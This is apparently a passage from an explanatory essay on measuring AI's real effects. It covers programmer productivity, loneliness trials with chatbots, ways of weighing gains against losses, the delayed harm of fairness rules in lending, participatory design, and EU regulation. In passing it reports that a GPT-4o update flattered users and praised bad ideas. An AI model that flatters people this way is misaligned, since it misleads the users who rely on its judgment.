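The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 on the Apple, Google and Chrome stores but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in the three months after release hasn't increased on any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether many of the extra apps are poor or users need longer to find the good ones.

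This study wasn't a randomised trial, so people may have adopted AI just before a busy period, which would exaggerate the effect. The researchers checked that adopters and the comparison group had followed similar trends beforehand, and they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. The data leave out most of the software that companies write for their own use, where AI might help more or less.

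### Well-being: a pleasant chat and a lonelier month

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, tested whether talking to chatbots helps lonely people. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, reports that people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly and empathetic chatbot, about as much as after talking to another person. A chatbot instructed to be useless had no effect. The benefit also appeared in a study where people had these chats every day for a week.

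Longer trials have been less favourable. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The first version of the paper reported some differences between these groups, such as slightly less loneliness with voice than with text, but the revised abstract reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

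People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw other people less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers allowed for differences at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and someone whose relationship ended during the trial might feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

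A much larger, preregistered trial did include a control group, who carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day, for 28 days, with an AI tool of their choice. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that 12,365 people took part, and that those who talked to AI found the conversations pleasant but became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and ate dinner alone more often. A developer who relied on users' ratings of the chats would have missed these effects. Other experiments found a similar problem with flattering answers, which users preferred.

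Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations might strengthen grievances or keep people brooding, leaving them less inclined to go out or call someone. The extra solitary dinners fit this explanation but don't prove it. The daily assignment, which the control group didn't have, may also have caused some of the harm. Going over personal problems for a month might lower people's mood even if they did it in a diary.

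Two smaller trials gave the comparison group something to do. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either with a companion chatbot or on word games. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish to connect with others in the first two weeks, but the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. Each day they texted a randomly assigned fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely.

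| Study | Chatbot group compared with | Length | Loneliness in the chatbot group |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | A deliberately useless chatbot, among others | 15 minutes | Lower |
| UBC | Writing a one-sentence journal | 2 weeks | No clear difference |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Word games | 3 weeks | No clear difference |
| Fréget and colleagues | Carrying on as usual | 4 weeks | Higher |

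Relief straight after a chat seems to be a poor proxy for how lonely someone feels weeks later. The trials that found no clear difference could easily have missed a small effect, so they don't contradict the French one. With about 100 students in each group, the university trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. In the French trial, researchers asked people to confide in an AI every day, so the result may not apply to someone who is housebound and has nobody else to talk to. Osmonbekov mentions a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, but without a comparison group it can't show that the chatbot was responsible.

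### Are the results already out of date?

By the time a trial is published, the tools it tested may be a generation or two old. This is a fair objection to the 19% slowdown, which was measured among particular programmers using the models of early 2025. METR no longer treats the figure as a description of current tools. Demirer and colleagues also find that each generation of tools has increased coding activity further, from 40% more commits with code completion tools to 180% more with all three generations.

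But better answers don't remedy every loss. In the example of 100 people with symptoms, a perfect model helped only three more. A student who has AI write her essay misses the practice however good the essay is, and she may be more tempted to use AI if it writes excellent essays. The French participants liked their conversations, so bad answers alone can't explain their loneliness.

Developers can still reduce such losses if they train assistants for the way people use them. An assistant could ask about the missing symptom, or help a student plan an essay without writing it. Only a trial with people can show whether they will put up with the questions or switch to an assistant that writes the essay.

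The French trial is the clearest test of assistants in use in 2026. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness*, gives dates from 5 January to 28 February 2026. The trial's result was the opposite of those from the short experiments of 2024, but it also lasted longer and used a different comparison, so the newer tools may not explain the difference. In medicine, the replication of the triage test used models from early 2026 but did not involve patients. Contractor and Reyes's experiment adds recent evidence on learning, but from a single study session. METR's second experiment covers the tools of late 2025, but its results were not reliable.

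Researchers in other fields may run into METR's difficulty. As people find assistants more useful, fewer will agree to work without one, and those who do will be less typical. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to take part. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, so that nobody could hold back the ones where AI helps most, but the tasks would be less like people's own work. Or it could assign each programmer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the experiment, but even fewer would probably sign up.

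## Who decides which outcomes count, and for whom?

Suppose a company learns from a trial that a new version of its feed raises well-being by 1 point for 90 of every 100 users and lowers it by 5 points for the other 10. The average effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = +0.4 points. That average doesn't settle whether the company should launch the new version, because someone still has to weigh the gains of the 90 against the losses of the 10. The result also depends on an earlier decision about what the well-being scale includes.

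In practice the company might see only the average change of +0.4, the same result it would see if every user gained 0.4. Each user experiences only one version, so the company can't identify the individuals who lost. It can compare averages for recorded groups, such as teenagers. But if teenagers are a tenth of the users, the company needs about ten times as many people in the trial to estimate the effect on them as precisely as the effect on everyone.

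### Three ways to weigh gains against losses

| Rule | Calculation for 100 users | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all gains and losses | 90 × 1 − 10 × 5 = +40 | Launch |
| Count changes double for the worst off (here, the 10 who lose) | 90 × 1 − 2 × 10 × 5 = −10 | Don't launch |
| Allow no group to lose more than 1 point on average | The 10 lose 5 each | Don't launch |

People who favour adding up gains and losses can point out that the winners could compensate the losers. If each of the 90 gave up 0.6 points, the 10 would receive 5.4 each, and everyone would end up 0.4 ahead. This works for money, but users can't transfer sleep to one another, and companies rarely arrange any compensation.

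Giving priority to the worst off reverses the decision to launch if a point for the losers counts more than 1.8 times as much as a point for the others. To apply this rule, the company must also know how well off people were beforehand. If the 10 losers had been the happiest users, the rule would favour the launch even more strongly than simply adding up the points does.

Whether a feed passes a limit on harm to groups depends on how the company defines the groups. If the 10 people harmed are spread evenly across ages and incomes, every age group and income group gains 0.4 on average, and the feed passes. If the groups are small enough, almost any change harms one of them, and the limit would block a change that helped 99 people enormously and left one person 2 points worse off.

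All three rules also depend on a scale that someone has already chosen. If the 90 are better entertained and the 10 sleep badly, somebody has decided how much entertainment makes up for bad sleep. Counting the bad sleep as 10 points instead of 5 would change the sum from +40 to −10. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that such comparisons are always possible, because some values may have no common measure. One alternative they mention is a partial ordering, which can leave two options unranked. That may be more accurate, but the company still has to decide whether to launch the feed.

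Some conflicts between objectives go away when a team looks for other designs. De Unánue and Sobrino cite studies of public-policy systems in which making a model fairer often barely reduced its accuracy. They suggest that considering only one model and leaving the rest of the project fixed makes the trade-off look more severe than it is.

### When a fairness rule backfires

Many proposed safeguards for groups apply to decisions but not to their later effects. One of them, demographic parity, requires a bank to lend to the same share of each group. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) showed that this can lower credit scores in the group it is meant to help.

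In their simulation, a borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. If *p* is the chance of repayment, then

expected change in score = 75*p* − 150(1 − *p*),

which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it profits only when *p* is above 0.8.

In an invented example with the same figures, a disadvantaged group has 100 members, of whom 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. A larger group has 400 members, of whom 280 have a 95% chance and the other 120 have a 40% chance.

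| Loans to the disadvantaged group | Who gets them | Average change in score across all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Only those with a 90% chance of repaying | +10.5 |
| 40 | Also those with a 70% chance | +12.0 |
| 70 | Also 30 people with a 40% chance | −6.0 |

Without a fairness constraint, the bank makes 20 loans to the smaller group (a lending rate of 20%) and 280 to the larger one (70%). Demographic parity requires the same rate for both groups, and the bank earns the most at 70%. Between 40% and 70%, each extra percentage point adds one loan in the smaller group, with an expected loss of 2 units, and four loans in the larger group, with an expected gain of 3. The bank therefore gives 30 people in the smaller group loans that they will probably fail to repay, because the higher rate lets it make more profitable loans in the larger group.

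Liu and colleagues simulated lending using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, requiring equal lending rates for Black and white borrowers lowered the average score of Black borrowers. With a tenfold loss, the bank lent more cautiously and the harm disappeared. Requiring equal lending rates only among people who would repay did no such harm in either case. But the researchers prove that this second rule can do so in other settings, and that neither rule is always better for the disadvantaged group.

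The model covers one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. In it, a fairness rule that increases lending to a group is more likely to help if the bank underestimates how reliably that group repays, because the bank would otherwise lend the group too little.

Liu and colleagues suggest targeting the outcome directly, by raising the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible within a limit on lost profit. In the example, this would mean making 40 loans and would cost the bank 10 of its 220 units of profit. However, both the bank and a regulator would need to know how loans affect borrowers. Even with that knowledge, about 8 of the 40 borrowers would default and lose 150 points each, so some people would again be worse off despite the average gain of 12 points.

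Later researchers have built delayed effects into training. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes methods that estimate a decision rule's later impact from what happens to people and use the estimate to choose a better one. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, prove that their algorithm keeps the probability of returning a model with unfair long-term effects below a level set by the user, who must also define what counts as unfair. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where constraints intended to increase fairness leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

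### Leaving it to designers and the market

Designers are reasonable candidates to choose the outcomes because they know their systems best, can run the trials, and lose customers if they choose badly. The lending model offers some support for this. Liu and colleagues prove that if every loan that profits the bank also raises the borrower's expected score, a bank that maximises profit never lowers a group's average score. In the example, the bank's own caution kept it from making the 30 bad loans.

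But the same caution denied loans to the 20 people with a 70% chance of repaying, who would have gained on average. The market protects people only as far as their interests coincide with the company's. That protection also depends on being able to leave, and a defendant can't move his case to a court that uses a better risk score. The hospital's patients could not have complained that the software treated their costs as a measure of their needs, because they had no way of seeing that it did.

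Public pressure sometimes gets a company to change a system quickly. OpenAI began to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of their complaints. Users may also have ways to press a company without leaving. Baumann proposes that music listeners coordinate what they do on a streaming platform so that its recommendations become fairer to emerging artists. Both remedies depend on people noticing the problem, which was easy when a chatbot praised bad ideas but is much harder when a feed causes one user in ten to lose some sleep.

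### Asking the people affected

De Unánue and Sobrino regard the choice of an objective as a political decision that belongs to stakeholders, not technicians. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried to put this idea into practice with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations.

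Over a year, the researchers worked with 23 people, including staff, donors, volunteers and employees of the recipient organisations. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, poverty rate, time since the last donation and other features. A program learned a model of each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and then choose whether the model or the rule represented them better.

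For each donation, every participant's model ranks all possible recipients. With *m* recipients, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. The program adds up the points and shows the top twelve recipients to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

Participants also judged how much each group's votes should count. On average they gave 46% of the weight to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. In a choice between two recipients, the other three groups could therefore outvote the staff only if they all agreed.

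When the researchers tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, without making the journeys longer. Most people came to trust the process, but one volunteer trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

How people were asked also affected their answers. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poorer recipients, but when she chose between two options at a time, she favoured short journeys. She kept the model based on her choices because she thought travel time mattered most in practice, though she might have ended up with the other objective in a different session or mood.

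This is good evidence that participants can set an algorithm's objective, since their models and votes determined the ranking. It is weaker evidence about the effects on hungry people, because the test used old records. The researchers also did not consult the people who eat the food. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them because, the researchers explained, these people generally knew nothing about how the food arrived and the charity had no contact details for them.

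#### Does participation change what gets deployed?

Governments consult people too, often with less effect. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents about three American cases.

| Place and system | How people took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County: scores for families reported to child welfare | The county held six meetings about the project | No document shows affected families taking part, or officials considering the objection that the tool treats poverty as a risk |
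| Detroit: facial recognition for the police | Residents opposed it at council hearings | The council renewed the contract, and a later ordinance let the police define emergency exceptions |
| Oakland: police surveillance technology | The council must consider a citizens' commission's advice before approving a purchase | Advice became a legal condition, but the commission later struggled to get documents |

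Pandey and Saxena attribute the pattern to what agencies can record. Officials can easily count meetings or list worries about data security, but they have no category for a demand not to use the system at all. The agency can still truthfully report that it consulted the community. Pandey and Saxena call this the legibility trap. They also cite a survey of more than 80 papers on participatory projects, most of which consulted people without giving them any power over the decision.

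The three cases were chosen to illustrate different versions of the problem, so they can't show how often participation fails. Official documents may also leave out changes that staff made quietly after a meeting. Still, in Allegheny and Detroit the main objections did not stop the systems, and people notice when that happens. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may wear participants out.

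Developers of language models have held similar exercises. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle from this work, about respect for people with disabilities, to the rules it used to train its Claude models. The addition changed a deployed objective, but only slightly, and the company decided which suggestion to adopt.

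One response to these failures is to make the input binding. Oakland partly did this by making advice a condition of approval, and the charity gave its participants votes. But a majority can vote for a feed that harms 10% of its users. Even when participants make the decision, they still have to choose a rule for weighing people against each other.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people with a stake in that role should agree on those standards. They think it is a mistake to aim at preferences, whether one person's or everybody's, because preferences change and conflict, and people form them from deeper values and reasons.

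*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) repeats the argument that a rater who picks the better of two answers is judging whether it is good of its kind, not revealing what the eventual user wants. A rater told to choose the more medically useful advice about back pain, for example, applies a standard from medicine. The paper adds that these judgments stay as they were when developers collected them, while users and the world keep changing.

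Standards can also replace the sum of preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, among other options, a contractualist approach, which broadly looks for principles that each person could accept. One version compares individual complaints and gives priority to the largest, however many people have smaller ones. Each of the 10 losers would lose 5 points if the company launched the feed, while each of the other 90 people would miss only 1 point if it didn't, so under this version the company shouldn't launch it.

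Professional judgment has sometimes reduced harm. According to a study that Pandey and Saxena cite, Allegheny's algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The county's workers reduced the disparity to 9% by considering each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's limits.

But a whole profession can also be wrong. Actuaries compared health algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, and the biased algorithm did well by that standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that a profession shouldn't set its standards alone, because everyone with a stake has to agree to them. That is a fair answer, but someone must then decide whom to invite and how much each voice should count, as the charity had to. People will agree most easily on the minimum that a role requires, such as not hiding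 a dangerous symptom from a patient, and least easily where one group's gain is another's loss.

### What the law requires

Legislators can bind unwilling companies and protect people who never use a product, and the public can vote them out. Yet governments have built some of the most harmful systems. Baumann's examples include Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which miscalculated social security overpayments and pursued vulnerable people for the money. A law requiring demographic parity in lending might also lower the credit scores of the people it was meant to protect.

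A law can avoid that mistake by requiring companies to investigate their effects instead of prescribing a formula. The European Union has largely done this with its Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. They must carry out an assessment at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Under Article 34, the assessment must cover fundamental rights and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

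The EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including those used to judge creditworthiness or select job applicants. Developers must monitor how such a system performs throughout its life. Before first using one, public bodies and some companies, including lenders that score people's credit, must assess its impact on fundamental rights. They have to name the groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms it might cause them, and say what they will do if those harms occur.

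These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that July. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

Neither law specifies how a company should weigh 90 small gains against 10 large losses. They also don't require randomised trials, so a platform can assess a risk to well-being without measuring anyone's well-being. Pandey and Saxena's worry that a duty to document effects may produce mostly paperwork applies here too. The main protection against this is outside scrutiny, which the Digital Services Act supports by giving approved researchers a right to request data from platforms.

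Enforcement of the Digital Services Act has changed at least one product. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over a version of its app that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos, because the company had launched it in France and Spain without first assessing the risks. TikTok withdrew the rewards, and that August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU. The Commission had to prove only that TikTok had skipped the assessment, not that the rewards had harmed anyone.

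The European Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for a misleading verification badge, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. A regulator can establish these transparency failures without estimating the platform's effect on users. In February 2026 the Commission addressed effects on users more directly when it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling and personalised recommendations might harm users' well-being.
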